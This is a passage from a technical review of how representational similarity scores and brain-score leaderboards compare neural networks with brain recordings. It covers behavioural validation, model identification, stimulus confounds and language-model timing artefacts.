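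Fusion raised d′ to 12.42 for the models and 21.45 for the brain areas, while averaging the scores did not produce such gains. Surprisingly, models trained without labels formed a single cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Fusion also spreads similarity between neighbours, which makes each cluster more uniform and shrinks the variance in the denominator of d′. Some of the gain may come from this smoothing rather than from combining scores, and applying the same procedure to one score at a time would show how much. The fused result shows which systems belong together, but it isn't enough by itself to identify the model most like a given brain.

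### Which scores follow behaviour

A score could separate families of models perfectly by detecting differences that don't affect what the models do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) therefore used behaviour as the standard for judging scores in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four designs, using eight similarity scores and 20 sets of images. Some sets kept the ImageNet categories but changed the pictures, for example to silhouettes, while others were for new tasks, such as classifying flowers.

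For each set, they trained a linear classifier on each model's second-to-last layer and recorded its answers to new images. They compared each pair of models' answers in several ways, such as whether the models made mistakes on the same images and whether they confused the same categories. This gave one table of behavioural similarity, which they correlated with the corresponding table from each score.

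| Score | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Regression, averaged over both directions | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures also agreed with one another much more (average correlation 0.85) than the similarity scores did (0.58), which makes behaviour a fairly stable standard, at least for these tasks.

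Much of the result seems to come from the coarse contrast between trained and untrained models. Procrustes separated the two groups with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. Every behavioural measure also separated them well, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 for separating convolutional networks from transformers. Of the similarity scores, soft matching separated those two architectures best, with a d′ of 1.61, but it was not among the three scores that followed behaviour most closely. The sensitivity to architecture that made it look good in Wu and colleagues' test is therefore of little use for predicting these models' answers.

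Regression did badly on the main contrast because a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations well, which keeps the average of the two directions high. The trained network may be able to reproduce most of what the untrained one contains. Trained networks still predict visual cortex better than untrained ones, because the brain responds to features that untrained networks largely lack.

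Yamins and Nayebi expect the ranking to reverse among networks that perform well. Their theory holds that hard tasks leave few possible solutions, so good networks should share features up to a linear map, though the number of copies of each feature can still vary. Because regression ignores that variation, they expect it to follow behaviour better than RSA or CKA does. They leave this prediction for future work, but it would be easy to test by repeating the comparison on trained networks alone.

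### What this means for a brain score

If two networks can predict each other's activity well and still behave differently, as the behavioural result suggests, a high encoding score is weak evidence that a model does the same thing as the brain area it predicts.

The model with the highest CKA or Procrustes score is not necessarily the one that behaves most like the animal. Bo and colleagues had noiseless data from every unit of both systems, whereas a brain recording samples a small share of the neurons. That sampling lowers CKA by an amount that can differ between models.

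The behavioural test also gave CKA and Procrustes an advantage, because each model's answers came from a linear classifier trained on the same layer that the scores compared. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is an average agreement between penalised linear readouts, and that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts. An animal's choices depend on everything between the recorded area and its muscles, and the brain may not read the area out linearly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change the results. They also note that two networks can behave alike for different internal reasons, so a good score need not match behaviour exactly.

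### Neural and behavioural scores on one leaderboard

A more direct test is whether the models with the best brain scores also behave most like people and monkeys. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined this in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, using Brain-Score results for the 80 models that had been scored on all 69 of the alignment metrics they considered, many of them behavioural. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.198. By the earlier formula, two metrics with that correlation would order about 44% of model pairs differently, compared with 50% for unrelated metrics. Correlations between neural and behavioural metrics were often low and sometimes negative.

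Each "metric" here is a whole benchmark, which combines a data set, a species, a brain area or task, and a formula, so this figure doesn't measure disagreement between RSA, CKA and regression. Brain-Score's benchmarks for neurons in V1 and IT use the same kind of regression, but the best model of V1 need not be the best model of IT. Behavioural metrics agreed with each other much more than neural ones did, especially when they came from the same experiment.

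Agreement also depended on the kind of behaviour tested. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, Ahlert and colleagues added a test in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Models' scores on this test correlated more with their V1 scores than with their other behavioural scores. Scores on a test of whether models and people attend to the same parts of an image did not correlate significantly with any other score. Most correlations in this set were not statistically significant, and the group was not certain that it had matched every model to the right weights.

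These results do not show whether CKA or Procrustes scores between models and neurons would predict behaviour better than regression scores do. Answering that would require calculating each kind of score for the same models and recordings, then comparing them all with the same behavioural data.

How a leaderboard combines its metrics can affect the ranking as much as the formula for each metric. At the time, Brain-Score's overall score was the unweighted average of a neural score and a behavioural score. Behavioural scores varied more, so they accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for neural scores (the two shares overlap). The top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores. Missing results distorted the ranking further, since only 88 of the 241 models had results on every metric used in the overall score.

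Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the same results. Putting every metric on a common scale before averaging gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original. Averaging each model's rank across the metrics gave a correlation of only 0.47. Rescaling changed little because a few models had extreme neural scores, which squeezed the other models into a narrow part of the scale. Averaging ranks avoids this problem but ignores the size of the differences between models.

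## Whether a high score identifies the right model

A leaderboard of brain scores is most useful if the top model works more like the brain than the models below it. Because researchers don't know which model of the brain is right, they can check whether the right model scores highest by putting an artificial network in the brain's place. They then score several candidates against it, including one with the same design as the network.

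### A known network in the brain's place

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran this test with six image networks: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines information across patches of the image with fully connected layers. Each network took a turn as the "brain", and the matching candidate was a network of the same design trained from different starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. They used the 3,200 object images from Brain-Score's IT benchmark, sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, and added no noise, which are better conditions than any real recording offers.

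Cross-validated ridge regression gave the correct design the highest median correlation for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different design scored higher. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, so a neuroscientist relying on these scores would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. In other layers, the correct design did not score statistically significantly higher than the other designs.

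Linear CKA always ranked the correct design first, but some rivals scored nearly as high, even when the correct candidate was an exact copy of the target. The narrow gaps were partly due to the limited sample of units. When Han and colleagues included every unit in the target layer, the correct design scored clearly higher than its rivals.

No candidate model is a copy of a real brain, so a more realistic goal is to identify the right kind of model. Han and colleagues tested this by removing the correct design from the candidates and checking whether scores could distinguish 12 convolutional networks from 14 transformers when the target belonged to one of the two families. Across three target networks, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the families in 15 layers, and regression scores did not in 10. Scores varied so much within each family that a researcher who tried only a few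 models could easily have picked the wrong family.

Brain-Score results on monkey recordings also differ little between models. Among the convolutional networks and transformers that Han and colleagues compared, the standard deviation of the regression scores was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. V1 was the exception, because networks with a first stage built to imitate V1 clearly outscored the rest. AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Since two networks with the same design score no higher than this, a regression score at that level can't show that a model and a brain share a design.

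### Recovering the model behind simulated judgements

Noise makes it harder to identify the right model, and neural noise is difficult to simulate realistically because it is correlated across neurons. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, simulated human choices instead, using a data set of about 4.5 million judgements in which people saw three of 1,854 object photographs and picked the odd one out.

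Their 20 candidate models were trained vision networks. If Y holds a network's responses to the photographs, a fitted square matrix W gives the similarities S = YWWᵀYᵀ, one for each pair of photographs. The odd one out is most likely to be the photograph left over from the most similar pair. For photographs a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)),

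where a larger T makes the choices more random. In the worked example, R's most similar pair among pictures 1, 2 and 3 is the two animals, so picture 3 is the likeliest choice. Without fitting, A's most similar pair is the two large objects, so picture 2 is the likeliest choice. But a W that doubles A's category unit and halves its size unit makes A's similarities identical to R's. If the only evidence were judgements generated from R, an unpenalised fit could never tell A from R, however many trials it used.

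Avitan and Golan first fitted each network to the human judgements and set T so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's. The majority choice of the other people correctly predicts one person's choice 67.8% of the time. They then generated choices from one network, refitted all 20 networks to those choices, and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted new ones best. They did this 600 times for each amount of data.

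With 20 candidate networks and a few thousand simulated trials, the right network scored highest less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The rate was below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to its top 500 principal components, so that each had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. With 30 candidates, the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even the kind of training (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text) could be identified only 73.7% of the time.

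The errors were systematic. One network, a version of ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions, repeatedly scored highest on choices that other networks had generated. Networks that had needed large changes to fit the human data were the hardest to recover. This is probably because the penalty on W favours small changes, so another network whose similarities were already close to people's could reproduce the simulated choices more easily than the network that had generated them.

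Limiting the fit made the right network easier to recover but lowered every network's accuracy on the human data. With the full W, several networks came close to the accuracy limit set by disagreement among people, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who chose the most accurate analysis method would have chosen the one least able to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan warn that their results do not show how severe this trade-off is for neural data, which contain many continuous measurements rather than one choice per trial.

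RSA without fitting has done better in a test with realistic neural data. Schütt and colleagues treated different cortical areas as rival models and, as Avitan and Golan recount, recovered the correct area from subsampled fMRI and calcium-imaging data (the latter detects active neurons by their fluorescence). The test may have been easier because RSA had no weights that could make one area resemble another, and because cortical areas may differ from each other more than networks trained on similar photographs do. This result shows that a noisy recording can contain enough information to choose between models, provided the models differ enough and fitting doesn't remove the differences.

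### The same score with different tuning

Scores that involve little or no fitting can also miss differences. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Some had an extra training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. In the others, most hidden units responded to several digits to varying degrees.

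In this paper, "decoding" metrics are RSA, CKA, Procrustes and other scores that compare population responses, and "encoding" refers to how the stimuli are divided among the units. Neither term refers to encoding or decoding regression. To measure encoding in this sense, Bertram and colleagues treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the stimuli. They compared the resulting clouds of points with a *Gromov–Wasserstein* score, which finds the matching of two clouds that best preserves the distances within each one.

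The table gives average scores relative to ordinary networks, over 20 random starting points.

| Score | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The specialised networks also used sets of units that overlapped less between digits, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28.2%, compared with 31.8% for ordinary networks. Accuracy on unblurred digits was nearly the same, at 98.3% and 98.6%.

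The three population scores were somewhat sensitive to specialisation. When Bertram and colleagues made the extra objective five times stronger in a single series of networks, RSA fell to 0.897, CKA to 0.936 and Procrustes to 0.925. These values would still look like a good match in most studies.

The result is less surprising because CKA and Procrustes similarity ignore rotation by design. Rotating R changes the tuning of both its units, but its CKA and Procrustes similarity with the original R stay at 1. Soft matching is sensitive to the change. A high CKA is therefore evidence about the arrangement of the stimuli, and a claim about the tuning of individual neurons needs a different measurement.

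Bertram and colleagues sampled neurons from the mouse retina and visual cortex, either across the whole range of response types or bunched around a few of them. Most population scores were near their maximum for both kinds of sample, so a recording that missed most of the retina's cell types could score almost as high as one that included them. The exception was a classifier that labelled each response by its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy on one set of V1 recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.20 for the bunched sample.

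The digit experiment used one small network and one way of making units specialise, which also changed how sharply they were tuned and how they connected to each other. Bertram and colleagues have not validated the Gromov–Wasserstein score on comparisons between models and brains. Their experiment is best read as proof that such cases exist, but it does not show how common they are.

### Changing a network's brain score without changing its answers

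The networks in the digit experiment came from separate training runs. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (September 2026) instead starts from one trained network and changes its weights while keeping its outputs almost the same. The method uses the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average squared change in output, to find the many directions in weight space along which the outputs hardly change. It takes a small step along these flat directions, makes a few corrections to restore the original outputs, and repeats, recalculating the directions when they are no longer flat. It can also steer the steps, for example towards a lower CKA with the starting network.

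In a vision transformer with 22 million weights, deliberately changing the weights by only 1.3% of their overall size lowered the network's highest CKA with its original version, over all pairs of layers, below its CKA with any of seven other trained networks and even with an untrained transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by less than one percentage point. Damage to the network can't explain the drop in CKA, because random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98.

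Steering the same transformer towards a larger one raised their average CKA from 0.78 to 0.96. The steered transformer still gave its original answer on 96% of the images used to constrain it and on about 90% of other images. The similarity between two networks can therefore depend on which solution training happened to reach, as well as on the task.

The researchers then steered the Brain-Score result for monkey IT. The partial least squares fit behind the official score is hard to optimise directly, so they used the accuracy of a simpler ridge regression as a proxy and measured the official score afterwards. These scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling, without the squaring that Brain-Score applies. They started with the top model on the neural leaderboard.

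| Network | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model, on the images and recording sites used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Top model, on images and sites not used for steering | not given | not given | 0.039 |
| Smaller transformer, on held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |

The scores of seven networks with different architectures spanned about 0.075 in the same analysis. Steering one network could therefore change its score as much as switching to another architecture, while leaving its top answer the same on at least 94% of images. Steering raised the score for IT but barely changed the scores for V1, V2 and V4.

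The range of 0.101 overstates the effect because the researchers had optimised the network for those same images and sites. The fairer figure for the top model is 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. The outputs were also fixed only approximately, and on a limited set of images. Ordinary training doesn't search for extreme scores, so two normally trained copies would probably differ by less. Still, differences of a few hundredths between models are too small to attribute to architecture or training objective without testing several copies of each model.

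### Does regression mostly measure regression?

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* that neuroscientists, lacking an agreed definition of a good model, adopted regression accuracy as a stand-in and then selected models that maximise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In their leading example, the most predictive models of a neural circuit contradicted key properties of that circuit.

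Their explanation is that linear regression has its own inductive biases, so choosing the highest-scoring models partly means choosing those that suit regression. In the worked example, raising the ridge penalty alone puts model B ahead of model A.

But regression accuracy depends on what a network has learned as well as on the regression method, as Canatar and colleagues showed for IT. The same group's position paper, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, has a more cautious title, and this narrower claim is easier to defend. In the circuit example, the top-scoring model is wrong in ways that matter, but one example can't establish how often this happens.

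Predicting a neuron's responses to ordinary images is also a weaker test than controlling the neuron. Researchers can use a model to generate images that should drive a neuron to a chosen level of activity, then show those images to the animal. Wang, Prince and colleagues report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) that models with high predictive accuracy vary widely in how well they control neurons.

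### Why hard tasks could force networks to agree

Another response to these results is that successful models should rarely differ much. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. They called this the *contravariance principle*, and Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of it into theorems.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement between layers. Under *weak alignment*, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's without losing any dimensions. Under *strong alignment*, the units match one to one, apart from their scale. Strong alignment implies weak alignment and, surprisingly, the reverse can also hold.

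The proof depends on the activation function. The ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so a unit's output has a bend where its input crosses zero. Suppose one network applies a ReLU to category and size separately, while another applies it to two mixtures of them. Before the ReLU, a rotation turns one network's activity into the other's. After it, no linear map can do so, because the bends fall in different places and a linear map can't move or remove them. If two networks are linearly related both before and after the ReLU, their bends must therefore coincide, and the units that produce them must match.

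This reasoning covers only units that the network uses, meaning that their inputs cross zero on the task's data and their outputs affect the next layer. Suppose a layer has d units, and any network of that design must use at least m of them to solve the task. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, at least a share m/d of the units must match one to one. For example, if the task needs 400 of a layer's 500 units, at least 80% of them match. A harder task has a larger m, so more of the units must match.

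By a second theorem, if two networks without redundant units agree at their final layer, they must also agree at the layer before it, and so on back towards the input. The exceptions form a set of measure zero in the space of weights, so a network with randomly drawn weights would almost never be one. Versions of both theorems also cover approximate agreement.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity score may matter little for networks that solve hard tasks. Their conclusion depends on the networks having no redundant units and on training not steering the weights towards the exceptional cases. Nobody has confirmed these conditions for brains or for most large networks. Training does not draw weights at random, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for it to favour the exceptions.

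In the steering experiments, one network's representation changed drastically while its answers stayed almost the same. This may not contradict the theory, because CKA can fall when features only change in strength or when one network has more copies of a feature, and neither change rules out a linear map between the two versions. Among networks trained on subsets of an image collection, the share of flat directions shrank as the number of classes grew, as the contravariance principle would suggest. That share was still large in the smallest network on the hardest task, so many different settings of the weights give nearly the same outputs. Yamins and Nayebi reply that having many spare weights doesn't imply having many spare units, and their theorems concern units. Removing units one by one and finding when performance fails would give a direct estimate of m.

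Even if its conditions hold, the theory doesn't make similarity scores good at identifying a model's design. Networks that solve the same hard task would share features whatever their architecture, which could explain why Han and colleagues found so little separation between convolutional networks and transformers. A high score would then be good evidence that a model and a brain share features, but poor evidence that they compute them in the same way.

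### Tests that tied models can fail

Two groups have applied further tests to models with similar scores, rather than looking for a better single number. The first checks how a model relates to the whole visual system. A good model of V1 shouldn't match higher areas just as well, because neurons in those areas respond to more complex features. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tests this with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos.

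The paper first scores 47 image and video models in the usual way, with RSA and ridge regression. It counts a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score falls within the best model's 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the ten people. For most brain areas, several very different models were equivalent to the best one. With ridge regression, the best models were at least as similar to one person's brain as another person's brain was, which is enough to pass the basic NeuroAI Turing Test.

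The paper then gives each brain region an *alignment pattern*, the list of its similarity scores with all 19 visual regions in another person. These patterns were consistent across people and distinct for each region. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of anatomical connections from a separate set of 1,065 people. A model layer's alignment pattern is the list of its scores with the same 19 regions, and the correlation between this pattern and a brain region's pattern measures how well the model imitates that region.

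No model's patterns matched those of a brain region as well as another person's did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores overall, had low pattern similarity for most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both measures left far fewer candidates and excluded the V-JEPA models from most regions. The test can reject a model that fits one area well only because it fits every area well, but passing it doesn't confirm that a model works like the brain, because a pattern is a list of similarity scores and leaves out whatever those scores don't measure.

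The second approach is to examine the predictions behind a score. In the worked example, A and B tie at a penalty of about 4.6, but A's predictions vary along both category and size, while B's vary only along category.

*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) measures this in real recordings, using fMRI responses from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs at least three times. For each visual area, the researchers split the repeats into halves and predicted one half from the other. The response dimensions that kept reappearing in these predictions formed the reference, weighted by how reliably they reappeared. The top three dimensions held 88.6% of the weight on average.

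They then predicted the area's responses from another person's brain or from a network, and measured how much of each reference dimension lay within the space of predicted responses. This *coverage* is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along a dimension and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. When the predictions came from another person's brain, the weighted average coverage was 0.959 for the top dimension and 0.868 over the top ten.

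The most useful comparison was between trained networks and untrained ones of the same architecture. In 29 such pairs, the two networks' prediction accuracies differed by 0.01 or less, so they would have tied on an ordinary benchmark. In 23 of these pairs, the networks differed more in coverage than 90% of the pairs of human brains with similarly close accuracy, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23. The researchers knew that the networks in each pair differed because only one had been trained, and coverage detected this difference when accuracy did not.

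Distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones is easier than choosing between two good models. Nakamura and colleagues tested only four architectures, on areas from V1 to V4. Their method needs repeated presentations of each stimulus, and it identifies the dimensions a model misses but not what they represent. Noise shared between the two halves of the data could also look like a reproducible dimension, although the results held up when the researchers balanced the halves across scanning sessions. High coverage applies only to the area, photographs and type of fit that produced it, so a model can recover every reliable dimension of V1's responses to one set of photographs and still be a poor model of V1.

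## How the choice of stimuli shapes the score

A similarity score describes how two systems respond to one chosen set of stimuli. If two features are correlated across that set, as shape and texture often are in photographs, a system that responds to one can be indistinguishable from a system that responds to the other. Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve this, because every measure is computed from the same two response matrices.

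The worked example avoids this problem because both categories appear equally often in both sizes. Suppose an experimenter instead shows 20 pictures: nine large animals, one small animal, one large vehicle and nine small vehicles. Category and size now have a correlation of 0.8. The table compares R with models A and B, and with a model whose only unit responds to size.

| Score against R | Stimuli | A | B | Size-only model |
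|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | four balanced pictures | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Linear CKA | 20 confounded pictures | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Unpenalised regression, R² | four balanced pictures | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unpenalised regression, R² | 20 confounded pictures | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

R responds mostly to category, but a model that ignores category now explains 71% of its variance. Category alone explains 93%, and the two together explain all of it, so 64% of the variance (71 + 93 − 100) could be attributed to either feature. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the two features would be just as correlated in held-out pictures of the same kinds. The bootstrap of Schütt and colleagues would not reveal it either, since it estimates how much a score would vary with new stimuli of the same kind.

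### High RSA from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the *mimic effect*. The stimuli in their simplest simulation are 100 points in a plane, in two clusters of 50. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, while in the other it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

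The same two systems can have a high or low correlation between their similarity tables, depending on the stimuli. In the first set of stimuli, the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 apart and lie in quite different directions (cosine 0.25). Both systems separate the clusters, so their tables correlate strongly. In the second set, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction (cosine 1). Only the first system can separate these clusters, so the correlation is low.

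The group then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between classes in a normally trained network. The new networks classified images perfectly with the pixel but little better than chance without it. On images with the pixel, their RSA score with the normal network was still about as high as the score between two normal networks. Networks trained with unrelated pixel positions relied on the pixel just as much but scored much lower.

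The same method also worked with a real recording. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched the RDM of monkey IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. This evidence is limited because the RDM had only 28 distances, from eight categories, and the group had chosen the patch positions to fit them. The monkeys had also seen the images without patches, whereas a real confound would be present in the images shown to both the monkeys and the networks.

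Their last simulation is closer to ordinary practice. It used 92 images from an influential study of human IT, in six categories such as human faces and animal bodies. This time the pixel positions depended only on the hierarchy of categories, not on the brain data, with animate categories near each other and faces nearer still. These networks again matched human IT as well as normal ones did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored lower. Any feature whose distances follow the hierarchy, perhaps texture or colour, could therefore produce a similar match.

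*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024) argues that popular data sets probably contain such confounds. The simulations show that confounds could contribute to a score, but they cannot show how much of any published score confounds explain.

One reply is that a representation is only a pattern of relations between stimuli, so two systems with the same RDM represent the stimuli alike by definition. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to a similar idea in 1999. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts their example, in which one person places dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both people's spaces, but the two people think of dogs differently. Even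 on the relational view, one has to say which stimuli the relations cover, because the match can disappear when the stimuli change.

### Backgrounds in the monkey benchmark

The main IT data set in Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, has 3,200 images of objects from eight categories on random backgrounds. This design is meant to make the score reflect object recognition. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) tests whether it does, using the fact that some of the images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds.

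One study fitted the usual regression to most of its images and tested it on 168 held-out pairs. In the control condition, the network received the image that the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background. For the four networks tested, the explained variance fell by more than half from the control condition to the swap condition.

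Swapping backgrounds can lower the score by more than their share of the prediction, because the regression then adds a prediction for the wrong background. If the object and background parts of the prediction are independent, and f is the object's share of the predicted variance, the swap multiplies the squared correlation by f². The score therefore halves when f is 0.71, with backgrounds supplying only 29% of the predicted variance. The actual drop was larger, so their share was presumably larger too, but the drop does not show that it was more than half.

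The experiment shows that the benchmark's score doesn't measure object recognition alone. It doesn't show that the networks and IT are unalike, because IT neurons may also respond to backgrounds, in which case the networks predicted something real about IT. The score that remains after the swap may not measure object recognition alone either, since the object's texture is the same in both images.

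### Features that dominate a set of stimuli

Even without a confound, the stimuli affect how much each feature contributes to the score. Simple features, as noted earlier, tend to take up more of a network's response variance than complex ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* found a similar bias toward common features. Networks learned to report features present in half of the examples and equally difficult ones present in a tenth. They reported all of them perfectly, but the rare features accounted for less of the variance in the last hidden layer.

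The paper attributes this partly to common features being learned earlier, but part of the effect follows from the features' frequencies alone. A feature present in a share p of the stimuli has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1. If a network responds equally strongly to two independent features with these frequencies, the rare one contributes about an eighth as much as the common one to the network's CKA with itself.

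The images and the task can also change which feature a network represents most strongly. When networks learned to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, this was colour for ordinary convolutional networks and shape for ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. When each image had three objects and the answers were yes or no, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

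Researchers can bring out a weak feature by holding a strong one constant. In the network described earlier, which had learned one easy and one hard feature, showing only stimuli with the same value of the easy feature would at least double the hard feature's share of the variance. Differences in the easy feature would also no longer obscure the hard one in an RDM.

### Timing, position and word rate in language

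The problem is harder in studies of language, because words arrive in sequence and brain responses at neighbouring moments are similar. A model's features can predict a recording because they change slowly over time or track when words occur, whatever the words mean.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested for this in three existing sets of recordings: Brain Treebank, Podcast ECoG and MEG-MASC. Language-model features had to predict held-out activity better than both a baseline of nuisance variables and the best of eight controls. Some controls were random numbers that matched the model features in number of dimensions or in similarity from one moment to the next. Another shifted the model's features in time, which preserved their temporal pattern but lined them up with the wrong words.

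Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the nuisance baseline, but none of those also beat the controls. Shifted features and random features were among the controls that most often scored best. Further tests checked whether models reproduced the pattern of similarities between brains, and whether removing a proposed mechanism from the model's features worsened the predictions it should. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the tests.

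The failures could have meant the tests were impossible to pass, so Jia included cases that should pass. An artificial signal passed every test, and repeated Brain Treebank recordings passed the test of similarity patterns when one recording took the place of the model. In Podcast ECoG, however, one person's recordings failed that test when used as a model of another's, so we can learn little about language models from failures there.

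The zeros are weaker evidence against language models than they appear. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings, so there was little predictive success for the controls to account for. MEG-MASC supplied 378 of the 414 comparisons. The rule is also strict, because the highest of several noisy control scores is high partly by chance. Jia limits the conclusion to the recordings and model features analysed, and does not claim that language models in general fail to match brains.

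Other recent studies examine one confound at a time:

- **Word rate.** Fast speech tends to contain less predictable words. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) therefore removed word rate from *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected each word is. The remainder still predicted the language network better than the auditory network, though the effect was modest.
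- **Word position.** *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared language models with and without information about word position, and found that this information was key to their brain scores. In models that read the words on both sides, however, the best scores without it came close to those with it, perhaps because such models can infer position.
- **Context.** *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that FastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, predicted brain activity at least as well as the context-sensitive model mBERT in all three languages tested.
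- **Timing in decoding.** *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) used a control that kept the features from real recordings but broke their link to the correct words. Any accuracy that survives must come from elsewhere, such as the language model that helps the decoder choose among 92 candidate words.

Removing a confound by regression is conservative but can remove too much. In the 20-picture example, regressing size out of category would attribute all of the shared variance (64%) to size, although R responds mainly to category. The surprisal effect that remained after regressing out word rate is therefore good evidence that surprisal has a separate effect, but that effect could be larger than estimated.

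### Which categories an analyst compares

Researchers can rarely say that a choice of stimuli gives the wrong answer, because they don't know the right one. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found a case where an independent answer exists. Phoneticians can place any vowel in a plane using the two lowest resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, which they measure from the sound. The distances between vowels in this plane form an RDM that doesn't depend on any model. The study compares models with acoustics rather than brain recordings.

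One study used RSA to score 27 representations against the vowel plane in 15 languages. These included pre-trained speech models, features computed directly from the sound's frequencies, untrained networks and an image model. The effect of interest was the 0.0545 gap between the pre-trained speech models and the frequency features.

The English data contain 28 vowel categories, and the gap was recalculated on repeated random subsets of them. Gaps from two random subsets of five categories differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the effect. Restricting the draws to subsets spread as widely as the vowels of real languages reduced this difference by about a fifth. The average gap hardly depended on the number of categories, changing by only 0.005 between five and 28.

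A larger set still made the ranking of models more stable. The table shows the rank correlation between two rankings of the same models in English.

| What differs between the two rankings | All 27 representations | 16 without the untrained networks and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Two random sets of 14 categories | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
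| Two random sets of five categories | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The choice of score changed the ranking more than the choice of categories did when there were 14 or more categories, but less when there were five. Five categories give only ten pairwise distances, and Spanish, Mandarin and Polish each have about five vowels.

Grouping the stimuli more coarsely can also favour some models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. Neuroscientists make the same kind of choice when they average responses within object categories before building an RDM, though the size of its effect on brain scores is unknown.

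### Choosing and reporting stimuli

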